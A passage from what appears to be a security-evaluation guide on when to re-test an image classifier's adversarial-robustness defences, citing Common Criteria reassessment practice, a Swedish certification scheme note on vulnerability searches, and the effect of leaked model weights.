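| New preprocessing, numerical precision, hardware or software library | Stored adversarial examples, masking checks and the minimum ensemble |
| A published attack that breaks a similar defence | That attack, adapted to the product |
| A clear change in the photographs people upload | The whole automated part, on a new sample |

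ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods also ties the frequency of testing during operation to the level of risk.

Old findings may need to be reassessed even if the product hasn't changed. When Common Criteria evaluators assess a product built from certified components, they reassess a known weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. An attack that the experts abandoned in 2026 because it needed too many days could become practical with a better AI agent, which is another reason to keep the log of failed attempts.

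New attacks can also appear between the test and the report. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the last search and the final version of the report. The marketplace's laboratory could apply the same limit to its search for new attack papers.

If the weights leak, this test doesn't need to be repeated, because the testers already had them. A claim that assumed a black-box attacker would no longer be valid as soon as the weights leaked.
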